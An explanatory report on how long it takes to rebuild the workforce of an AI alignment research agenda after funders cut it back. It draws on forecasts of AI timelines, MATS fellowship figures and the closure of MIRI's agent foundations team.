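# How long it takes to rebuild an alignment research agenda's workforce after it has been cut back

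## What a research talent pipeline is and why an agenda may be cut and wanted again

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they are pursuing something else. Researchers work on separate agendas, which are lines of research with their own questions and methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal activity. Agent foundations researchers mostly use mathematics to study what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason and choose. The skills overlap only partly, so researchers who leave one agenda can't simply be replaced with researchers from another.

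A research talent pipeline is the stages through which an agenda gets its researchers, from first recruitment to the point where they supervise others. When funders and laboratories end or sharply reduce their support for an agenda (called deprioritization), trainees and mentors find other work and the pipeline empties. If funders later decide that the agenda matters, they can restore its budget in weeks, but rebuilding the workforce takes longer, and how much longer depends on how the pipeline works.

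### The stages of the pipeline

Recruitment comes first. Most recruits to alignment are students or people early in a technical career, who meet the subject through a university group, an online course or a friend. Their initial training takes some weeks or months and consists of reading, exercises and reproducing known results. They then do a mentored project, usually lasting a few months, on a problem that an experienced researcher has chosen or approved. Fellowships such as MATS, which pairs trainees with mentors, exist mainly for this stage.

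The new researcher then takes a first job or doctoral place, at an AI company, a nonprofit or a university, and still works under supervision. Researchers become independent when they can choose and finish useful projects without close supervision, though they may still have an employer and a manager. Some independent researchers go on to mentor others, choosing good problems for them and guiding their work.

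Real careers don't always follow these stages in order. Some people publish before they join any program, and an experienced engineer who moves in from another team can skip the early stages. People also drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. If, for illustration, 70% of people made it through each of the five steps between stages, about 17% of the original recruits would become mentors. A program can therefore do very well at its own stage and still add very few mentors.

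A cut also affects the stages of the pipeline at different times. Students choose topics partly based on the jobs available, so recruitment can stop while all the mentors are still working. The agenda looks healthy at first, and the shortage appears some years later, when the students who weren't recruited would have become independent researchers.

### Three lead times that people confuse

There are at least three answers to how long it takes to train an alignment researcher, depending on what the researcher must be able to do afterward. The lead time is the time from the decision to expand an agenda until the added people can do the work.

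A first paper has the shortest lead time, often less than a year. A trainee with a good mentor can produce one in one or two projects because the mentor does most of the hard parts, which are choosing the question, judging which results would interest anybody, and knowing when to give up on an approach. The paper is therefore weak evidence of what the trainee would do alone.

The lead time to independent work is longer, mainly because feedback is slow. A researcher finds out whether a problem was worth choosing only after working on it for months. Someone whose projects last four months gets three lessons a year, and some will be ambiguous. Coding and experimental technique improve much faster because a bug shows up the same afternoon.

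Becoming a mentor takes longer still. A mentor has to judge problems that someone else will work on, and see why a project is stuck without having done the experiments. They also need more good ideas than they can use themselves. Many strong independent researchers never reach this point, or reach it and prefer to do their own work.

The lead time to mentoring matters most for growth, because the pipeline both produces mentors and depends on them. Suppose an agenda has four mentors who can each supervise two trainees a year, so it can take in eight. If a funder doubles the budget, the agenda can still take in only eight a year, unless each mentor accepts more people and gives each of them less attention. Papers will appear in the first year and some new independent researchers a few years later, but the intake will stay at eight until someone from the first cohort starts to mentor. If that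 takes five years, the extra money will add hardly any trainees until then. Some of the original four mentors will also have left by that time, which reduces the intake further.

The same loop makes losing a mentor much more damaging than losing a trainee. A trainee who leaves is one future researcher lost, but if one of those four mentors leaves, the agenda loses two trainees a year and, later, anyone those trainees would have taught. Ways around the loop include hiring experienced people from elsewhere, borrowing mentors from a neighbouring agenda and handing part of the work to AI systems, though how well any of these works is an empirical question.

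### Why funders cut an agenda

Some agendas are cut for ordinary reasons. Results disappoint, the leading researchers stop believing in the approach, a large donor has a bad year, or a laboratory wants the same people for more urgent work. Mentors are scarce across the whole field, so deciding to expand one agenda can mean deciding to shrink another, even if nobody describes it that way.

Timelines, meaning estimates of when AI systems will reach some stated level, are a different sort of reason. They can change the case for an agenda without anyone having learned anything about the agenda itself. The argument is easiest to see with numbers. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, put the chance of an "automated coder" at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. (An automated coder is an AI so good at programming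 that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. The forecast supposes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.)

Suppose people need the results of two agendas before that milestone, and one will deliver in January 2030 and the other in January 2035. On Halstead's numbers, the faster agenda has a 40% chance of being in time and the slower one 20%, so the slower one has to be worth twice as much, if it succeeds, to deserve the same support. Shorter timelines usually increase that ratio. Agent foundations and other theoretical work tend to be among the slower agendas.

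But a 20% chance is well above zero, so the argument doesn't justify cutting the slow agenda completely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi similarly says that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. It is hard to establish how far funders reason like this, because a cut usually has several causes and any forecast behind it often stays private.

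An agenda can come back into demand for equally varied reasons. The favoured approach may fail, or an incident may show that a neglected problem is real. Timelines may lengthen, either because progress slows or because governments and companies deliberately slow it. Longer timelines make a slow agenda more worthwhile and also provide some of the time needed to rebuild it. Rebuilding is harder when funders neglect an agenda while the danger looks distant and then want it within a year or two. In that case, the outcome depends on the warning time, which is the interval between the evidence that an agenda is needed and the date by which its results are needed. If the warning time is shorter than the lead time, the people already working on the agenda will have to do the work.

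### How the forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts have moved quickly in both directions. One long series comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that a user called Anthony opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in January 2020. "Weakly general" here means that a single system can pass a fixed list of tests. At the end of August 2025, the median date among 1,674 forecasters was 19 April 2027. Two months later it was 17 October 2027, and by late July 2026 it was August 2028.

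For planning a workforce, the time remaining until the weak milestone is more useful than its forecast date. The time remaining went from about 20 months to 24 and then 25, a much smaller change than the dates suggest, because for most of that year the median date moved later about as fast as time passed. The median then moved earlier again. In a copy of Metaculus's question list from 26 October 2026, it is 3 September 2027, which is only ten months away and almost the same date as a year before, though forecasters still put a quarter of the probability after November 2029. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the median for the site's stricter question, on the first "general" AI system, moved two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030.

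The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier while Metaculus's were drifting later. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, his median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Over the roughly three months between forecasts, Lifland's expected time remaining fell from roughly six years to a little over four.

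Only part of that shift came from new observations. The forecasters rely on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR had released a new version of the measure, and recent models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The threshold went from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at 80% reliability. A reasonable person could have left it unchanged. A funder who reallocates mentors because of such a median is therefore acting partly on data and partly on one forecaster's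 judgement of how good a new model is.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project tried two more ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method, and the project's forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

On 5 November, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI.

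Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone differs from the automated coder, so the new dates don't continue the April series. But Kokotajlo had also forecast the superhuman researcher in August, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In under three months, his expected time remaining therefore fell from about 28 months to at most 14. The speedup also surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much by November as they now inferred from METR's report.

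There are good reasons to treat the new dates as uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central finding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on tasks done inside the company. From June to October, the length of task that AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly there than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend would imply. METR looked only at Anthropic, while Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed, so both could be right about the companies they studied. thezvi accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus timeline of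 a few years rather than a few months, even among people who fear extreme risks from AI.

A deliberate slowdown would push the dates back again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents.

### Two questions about rebuilding

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, nobody recruited today is likely to be mentoring by then. Alignment work would depend on the people already doing it, whoever can move across from nearby work, and whatever the AI systems themselves can do. Rebuilding a neglected agenda matters if progress turns out slower or companies and governments slow it down. After the past year's forecasts, it would be rash to rule out either possibility. A funder who responded to each swing in the forecasts with a full cut or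 a full restart would be stopping and starting a process that takes years, based on evidence that changes every few months.

The remaining questions are how long it takes to rebuild an agenda's workforce after a cut, and how many mentors and how many new trainees a year the agenda needs in the meantime so that it can grow again when somebody wants it.

Nobody has documented a large alignment agenda that was dismantled and then rebuilt. Training programs have figures on their alumni, but the programs are young and few alumni have had time to become mentors. Agent foundations lost a central team, but it was only a handful of people. The large AI companies have mostly reassigned experienced staff and have published little about how long those people took to become useful. Other fields have longer records, including German universities after 1933, neural network research in the decades when it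 was unfashionable, and nuclear submarine design. Those cases cover whole careers and sometimes whole generations, but they involve chemists or naval engineers, whose training and institutions differ from those in alignment.

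## MATS: from application to independent research

MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs what is probably the largest full-time fellowship for new alignment researchers. It also publishes a good deal about its applicants, fellows and mentors, which makes it the best-measured route into alignment research. The figures are good for the early stages but sparser for later ones, and there are hardly any for the last stage, when former trainees start to mentor others.

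### From application to the end of the extension

For its Autumn 2026 cohort, MATS took general applications from 12 May to 7 June. Applicants who passed an initial evaluation then applied to "streams", which are small groups of fellows working on one research agenda under one or more mentors. Depending on the stream, they also did coding tests, work tests or interviews. Decisions went out in late July and early August. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the main program lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and fellows can then apply for a funded extension, which lasts six months by default and can be followed by an application for six more.

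If extensions start in mid-December 2026, someone who applied the day applications opened will finish a six-month one in June 2027, 13 months after applying, or a 12-month one in December 2027, after 19 months. The main program takes up little more than two of those months, and the wait between the opening of applications and the start of the program takes four and a half. The wait is at least as long for the Winter 2027 program, which starts on 19 January, because MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026.

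Some mentors add a trial period. Applications for the Summer 2026 stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, were due on 23 December 2025 (MATS, 2025). About 32 candidates would do a five-week online trial in February and March, and about eight of them would join the main research program from June to late August. The main program would end eight months after the application deadline, not counting any extension.

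A funder who wanted more people in one particular agenda would have to allow extra time before applications open, since MATS must choose mentors before anyone can apply to their streams. Newcomers may also have to wait for the next cohort, though that wait is getting shorter because MATS moved from two cohorts a year (MATS, 2025) to three in 2026. Funding takes less time to arrange. For each extension fellow, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, so six months costs about $94,000, excluding the mentor's time.

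A fellow who finishes the extension isn't necessarily an independent researcher. MATS offers the extension to fellows who show promise of working independently, which implies that most of them can't do it yet. In the Summer 2023 round, MATS expected extension fellows to write up what was usually their first publication, while most of their mentors met with them less and less often. So after 13 to 19 months, a successful fellow has a paper and some practice at working with little help, but nobody has had time to find out whether that fellow can choose the next problem alone.

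The 13 to 19 months also exclude the time fellows spent learning before they applied. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 study for MATS by yams, Jones and colleagues, reports that the skills needed to contribute meaningfully usually take years to develop. With only ten weeks, MATS found it more reliable to pick applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. The timetable therefore applies to people who are nearly ready, and there may not be many of them for an agenda that requires unusual preparation.

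### More mentors, with fewer fellows each

MATS has published the numbers of both fellows and mentors for these cohorts:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from a page that MATS wrote before the program began, so the final numbers may differ slightly. From Summer 2023 to Summer 2026, the number of fellows doubled and the number of mentors rose more than sixfold. If each mentor in 2026 had taken four fellows, as in 2023, there would have been 400 fellows. MATS grew by adding mentors and, on these figures, not by giving each mentor more fellows. The number of fellows per mentor was already falling in winter 2023–24, when MATS added five mentors and only three fellows.

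MATS doesn't define "mentor" on these pages, and it may now use the word more broadly than it once did. The Summer 2026 program includes a "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations share one application process. Each project has a primary mentor, and some also have co-mentors, who may be just as involved or may only attend meetings as needed. If MATS counts co-mentors among its 100 mentors, some fellows have two or three mentors each, and primary mentors average more than 1.2 fellows.

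Fellows are also distributed very unevenly among mentors. If Nanda took the eight fellows he planned to, the other 99 mentors had 112 between them, barely more than one each. MATS says he has worked with about 60 fellows so far, equal to more than a tenth of the 446 it counted over its first four years, though his 60 may include people who never joined the main program. An agenda that lost a mentor like that would lose a far larger share of its throughput than of its mentors.

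Mentoring a MATS fellow takes as little as an hour a week, or 10 to 12 hours over a program, which probably helps explain how MATS found so many mentors. Some mentors give a lot more time. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, two or three hours a week is common, and one agent foundations mentor offers each fellow an hour alone plus a two-hour group meeting. MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows weekly and help them plan projects and get unstuck, so mentors can concentrate on the research.

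The quality of mentoring may have fallen as the number of mentors grew. In its 2024 survey of alumni, MATS found that less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. MATS went from 15 mentors to 100 in three years, so it must have taken on many beginners. It hasn't published a comparison of fellows with new and experienced mentors, but if those with new mentors do worse, the growth in the table is smaller than it looks.

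Adding up the mentors of successive cohorts would count some people more than once. Ten of the 15 mentors in Summer 2023 had also mentored the previous winter. A third cohort each year lets in more fellows, but if the same people mentor all three cohorts, they have to spend more time mentoring.

### Who gets in, and where they go afterwards

MATS has plenty of applicants. Its analysis *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for Summer 2026, for about 120 offers. The analysis has no named author and sits on a separate website, but one of its figures can be checked. It reports 1,454 completed applications for Summer 2025, which had 98 places, giving an acceptance rate of 6.7%. That is close to the figure a MATS co-director gave in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, of about 7% of those who completed every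 stage. The analysis's tables are probably more reliable than its commentary, which says the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree is growing, although the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%.

With 18 applicants for every place, selection alone takes up a lot of mentors' time. In Summer 2026, MATS centralised the early stages. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and further scoring narrowed the field. About 600 people in the experimental track then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

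An agenda can lack good candidates even when the overall pool is large. In Summer 2023 the acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 31% depending on the mentor, and one mentor took nobody because no application was good enough. The retrospective on that cohort is also the best record of what happens after admission. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants for a training phase, and 60 went on to the research phase. Of those 60, 33 applied for the extension and 25 got in, which is 42% of the research fellows. This is lower than the success rate of about 80% that MATS often mentions for recent extension applicants, because nearly half of the 2023 fellows never applied. Some of them may have had jobs or doctorates to go to, so not applying isn't the same as dropping out.

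MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. A slightly earlier announcement gave the share as about 80%. Neither figure comes with a description of how MATS traced people or what it counted. The category is also broad enough that someone who trained in agent foundations and now tests commercial models for dangerous behaviour would presumably count as a success. They may be one for the field, but agent foundations has lost a researcher. Planning a rebuild requires the retention share within each agenda, which MATS doesn't give.

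The surveys give more detail about what alumni do but cover fewer of them. In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni answered, 46% of those from the first four programs. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were "conducting alignment research independently". Independence here seems to mean having no employer. Some of that 29% may choose excellent problems without help, and others may have been living on short grants because they couldn't get a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue. It is just as hard to tell how many of the 49% choose their own problems, since an employee's manager may choose every project.

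A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, a little over a quarter of the fellows MATS had trained by then. An unsigned analysis on the same site breaks down 106 of them by cohort. In every cohort, at least 83% of respondents reported working for an AI safety organisation. But MATS warns that engaged and successful people were the most likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's effect.

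The answers about publications are more useful because they differ between earlier and later cohorts. Of the 33 respondents from the eighth cohort, who had just finished or were still in the program, 36% had published something, compared with 73% of the 30 from the seventh cohort, which ran the previous winter. The groups are small and the survey didn't track individuals over time, but the pattern fits a first publication within a year of starting. These publications may be modest, since the most common kind in the 2024 survey was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

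### How long until a fellow is independent, or mentors others?

Nobody has measured the time from entering MATS to independent work, but the Summer 2023 retrospective has some related evidence. Fellows gave an average rating of 6.9 out of 10 for how much the program had improved their ability to adjust their research direction on their own. Mentors gave an average of 8.1 for how strongly they wanted each fellow's research to continue. Both results are encouraging, but the first measures improvement from an unknown starting point, and for the second, mentors may partly have been rating their own ideas. Only about a quarter of the fellows had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned, and the rest were in between.

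Planning for fellows to become independent in less than 19 months means assuming that typical fellows are ready before MATS's longest form of support ends. Some surely are. In Summer 2023, 23% of fellows had a PhD or were working on one, and someone who has already run several research projects in a field such as physics may only need to learn which questions matter in alignment. For a fellow with a bachelor's degree and some programming experience, two or three years seems more realistic, but that is a guess based on the sequence of stages.

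The record on mentoring is worse still, because MATS hasn't published how many of its alumni have become mentors or how long they took. Some have done so within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, has been both a MATS fellow and a MATS mentor, and another alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that he or she was leading a team and mentoring. MATS could get the missing figures fairly easily by comparing its lists of past fellows and current mentors. But the first program ran in the winter of 2021–22, so nobody has been an alumnus for five years. Any average calculated now would be too short because it would leave out alumni who start mentoring later.

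The two MATS surveys also don't compare fellows with people who took other routes, such as doctoral students who began at the same time. A doctorate usually takes three to six years, depending on the country, and is supposed to produce someone who can do independent research. Many people do both, so the months at MATS and the years in graduate school aren't simply alternatives. One alumnus turned an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project, and another paused a PhD to join Anthropic.

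The only evidence about people who try to learn alone is anecdotal. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes the four years a programmer in southern Japan spent trying to become an alignment researcher. He had a computer science degree and, for nine months, funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He kept switching topics and starting from scratch, and he studied the basics of machine learning three times. When his funding ended, two other funds turned him down. Asked later what would have helped, he described a patient mentor with time for a weekly call, who would have told him to spend a year or two learning the foundations before attempting any projects. This is only one case, and it may not be typical, because he lived far from other researchers and people who succeed alone have less reason to write about leaving. Still, his account suggests that mentors can keep people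 from spending years on badly chosen problems.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman carried out every interview and wrote the report, which he described as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It doesn't count how many people held each view. MATS also chose the organisations and has an interest in the subject, since it raises money to train researchers. Even so, the interviewees decide whether to hire MATS fellows, and they described a problem that MATS can't solve by training more fellows.

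Their organisations lacked senior people who could supervise. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and money doesn't change that. So the organisations hire very selectively, looking for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would take up supervision they can't spare. This is awkward for new researchers, because employers want them to be independent already, and people usually become independent by working under someone good for a few years.

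Fellowships help by letting a mentor observe someone's work for months. But experienced employers told MATS in interviews that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher is independent or does good work only under close supervision. Some wanted longer evaluations. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would test for fit with one organisation and produce less research. Funders therefore can't safely assume that this summer's fellows will be independent researchers next year.

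The 2024 study drew on 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, and sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, "Connectors" come up with new agendas and link theory to experiment, and "Amplifiers" manage and communicate. Most organisations wanted Iterators, because the large AI companies had backlogs of experiments and small groups tended to form around one Connector and didn't need another. An Iterator hired from outside the field could still need six months or more of extra training. According to yams and colleagues, hiring a Connector from outside was nearly impossible, since people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by spending a long time doing it with others.

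By late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, partly because they expected AI to do more of the routine experiments. These are forecasts, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked. The difference in lead times matters more for rebuilding. Good programmers can do useful work within months on an agenda that mostly needs experiments, but not on one that depends on conceptual judgement, so the agendas that funders find easiest to drop when timelines shorten may also take the longest to rebuild.

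### Are mentors really the main limit?

MATS has named different bottlenecks over the years. The Summer 2023 retrospective cited mentor time, and the 2025 interviews pointed to senior supervisors. *AI safety undervalues founders* cites a shortage of training programs and of people who start organisations. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* advertises a new track for the Autumn 2026 cohort on the grounds that successful organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling".

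The evidence that a shortage of mentors limits how many fellows MATS can admit is weaker than it first appears. In 2023 MATS was also short of money. Mentors set the maximum number of fellows they would take, and MATS allocated a limited number of places within those caps, so a larger grant might have raised the intake at once. Few others were offering to mentor then, and MATS turned down only about two of them. But MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that two years later, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 served. The MATS co-director says only 27% of mentor applicants were accepted for the winter 2026 program.

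Plenty of people are now willing to mentor, but MATS's rejection rate for mentors doesn't show whether enough of them would be good at it. MATS may be turning away capable mentors because it lacks money and desks, or it may be turning away people who would waste a fellow's summer.

The co-director's argument for founders rests on growth rates. He writes that applications from mentors grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from would-be fellows grow faster, but the number of researchers working in the field grows by a factor of only 1.25. Over three years, mentor applications would grow to 3.4 times their starting number, while the number of researchers would about double. If the rates are right, a growing number of people want to do the work but aren't yet doing it, and new organisations would give them places to work. He offers little support for the rates, and he admits that the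 post consists largely of "hot takes" and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

One commenter objected that growth doesn't require founders, because the large existing organisations can absorb many people. The 2025 interviews only partly support this. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow but didn't because of internal limits on headcount. Most technical organisations, though, hired so few juniors because nobody could supervise them. A new organisation has the same problem, since it also needs a mentor, who usually has to leave another team.

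A shortage of managers is a more likely bottleneck in one part of the field. In the 2024 interviews, groups growing from about 10 staff to 30 wanted managers more than extra researchers. The common claim that a lack of research leadership holds back the whole field is only somewhat accurate, according to yams and colleagues, and applies mostly to mid-sized organisations. Even there, people skills often mattered more than research insight. Good managers can come from other fields, so a shortage of them should be quicker to fix.

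Most of the disagreement comes from treating mentoring a fellow and supervising an employee as the same job. A busy researcher can give one fellow an hour a week for ten weeks, and MATS has found around a hundred people to do something like that. Training someone to work independently takes regular attention for a year or more from a person whose judgement is worth learning, and the employers MATS spoke to had run out of such people. Scarce supervision is therefore the most likely limit on how fast trainees become independent, though money or places may limit how many become fellows. The evidence is a set of interviews by an organisation with a stake in the answer. Nobody has tested it by, for example, paying senior researchers only to supervise and counting how many trainees become independent.

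For an agenda that has fallen out of favour, what matters is how many MATS mentors work on it, not how many the program has in total. MATS determines this when it selects mentors, and in 2023 its staff said their choice depended partly on their funders' preferences. A third of that summer's projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI behaviour and a fifth were in mechanistic interpretability, while agent foundations and several other neglected agendas got a smaller share. In a comment on the post about founders, one critic complained that MATS had since dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. The co-director disagreed that the fellows had got worse, but described a growing shift from theoretical to experimental mentors and agendas.

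MATS still had an agent foundations stream in Summer 2026. If a neglected agenda kept two mentors in such a program, they would take between two and nine fellows per cohort at the ratios MATS has reported since 2022, regardless of how many people applied to the other streams.

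## Agent foundations after MIRI closed its team

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it is deciding about. Textbook decision theory mostly puts the agent outside the problem, choosing from a full list of possible worlds. A real AI system is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it may be able to change itself or build a successor. Abram Demski, one of the agenda's main researchers, studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that made it safe. This is hard because the new version may be more intelligent than the old one, in which case the old one can't predict its actions in detail and has to trust it on general grounds.

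For years the best-known employer in agent foundations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in mid-2024. The team was small, but its closure is the clearest case so far of an alignment agenda losing its host institution, and enough time has passed to see what happened to some of the team's members.

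### How MIRI withdrew

MIRI stopped trying to expand its agent foundations team about three years before it let the team go. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013, according to MIRI (2024), but from 2017 to 2020 MIRI gave priority to a new set of alignment projects that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this newer push had "largely failed". He wasn't referring to agent foundations, but MIRI cut back its alignment research generally from about then. During 2021 and 2022 it kept the agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it. MIRI turned to communications and AI governance in 2023, and the team left at the end of June 2024.

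MIRI wasn't short of money. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years of its new plans (MIRI, 2024).

MIRI explained in the newsletter announcing the parting that the team's original sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, had come to doubt that this kind of work could produce significant results soon enough as AI capabilities advanced. This was part of the reason for the closure. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, before they decided to separate from it completely.

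In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. Nine years is probably enough to train newcomers until they can mentor others, so these timelines alone wouldn't have made the agenda hopeless.

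The leaders also thought the problem was extremely hard and that the field understood vastly less than it needed to. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should look for ways to raise that level first. If forecasts moved five years later, someone with that view would have little reason to return to agent foundations, while a funder who had dropped the agenda purely because of timelines would have a reason to return.

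The decision puzzled some outsiders, since MIRI now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, which would give slow research more time. One commenter under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host work on the problems that the extra time is meant for. A staff member replied that the leadership didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the work existed. There was some dissent inside MIRI too. When MIRI announced its new strategy, employee Lisa Thiergart argued that research was its real advantage beyond the short term. She wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

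### What the researchers did next

MIRI expected the team's members to continue as independent researchers. Discussions about the team's future took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024, and then he had to apply for grants and look for jobs. A little over a month after losing his post, he still had no funding and had set up a page where readers could pay him monthly. If "much" means half, he lost three months of research before July and some weeks after it, or about a third of a year's work. His colleagues may have lost more or less.

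But he stayed in agent foundations. People inside and outside MIRI told him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing, and in 2026 he was teaching newcomers through two programs. The agenda lost some months of his work because of the cut, and it could easily have lost him as a mentor.

Building a new institution went less well. One supporter had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team. The supporter concluded that a separate organisation could raise money and set its agenda without depending on leaders who didn't believe in the work. Supporters set up AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) and applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The supporters raised relatively little, and the researchers mostly went on applying individually.

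According to Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, MIRI still does a small amount of alignment research. Duleba formerly managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half and worked on the launch of its book. On 1 January 2026 she switched to full-time technical alignment research. Despite her strong software background, she spent the first part of the year mostly studying.

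### Living on small grants

Independent researchers have no employer to pay them between projects, so they depend on small grants. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, told would-be independent researchers in 2021 that he expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually had an answer in a month. At that rate of pay, ten independent researchers would cost $900,000 a year, about a sixth of what MIRI expected to spend in 2024. Prices have risen since, but sustaining a small theoretical agenda still costs little by the standards of AI research.

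Wentworth recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, a funder that began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. It could pay individuals as well as organisations, and it took risks on people without credentials. It also turned down people who later proved worth funding. One researcher took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 and applied to the fund after writing about alignment in his free time for a year or so. The fund rejected him and gave him advice he had little time to follow. Somebody passed his application around, and a different funder made him an offer a few months later. If the field had had only one funder, he would have had to wait much longer or give up.

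In 2026 the fund's managers closed it, saying that other funders now make many grants of the same kind, that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that unusual grants, including those to individuals, created legal difficulties for the charity that hosted the fund. They chose not to hand the name to a new team because they thought the fund's reputation depended on particular people's judgement.

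Two successors will share the remaining balance. The old managers will oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of it, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making system run by Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, which takes applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals.

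There will probably be more money than before. Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. The bigger change is in who decides. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. An unfashionable agenda might do well under this system, because it needs only one keen evaluator and one funder who trusts that person, but it may get nothing if no evaluator understands the mathematics.

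The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the old arrangement, but it funds early-stage projects, so someone who needs another year's salary in the sixth year of a theoretical program may not qualify. Its staff will also have to learn which theorists are worth backing, which the old managers had been doing since 2017. Independent researchers are likely to notice the difference when they renew their grants, and a few months without pay is enough to make some of them look for a job.

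### How newcomers train now

MIRI used to bring in newcomers through its own workshops and a summer fellowship. Today newcomers can choose between several small programs, but none of them covers all the training from first lesson to independent work.

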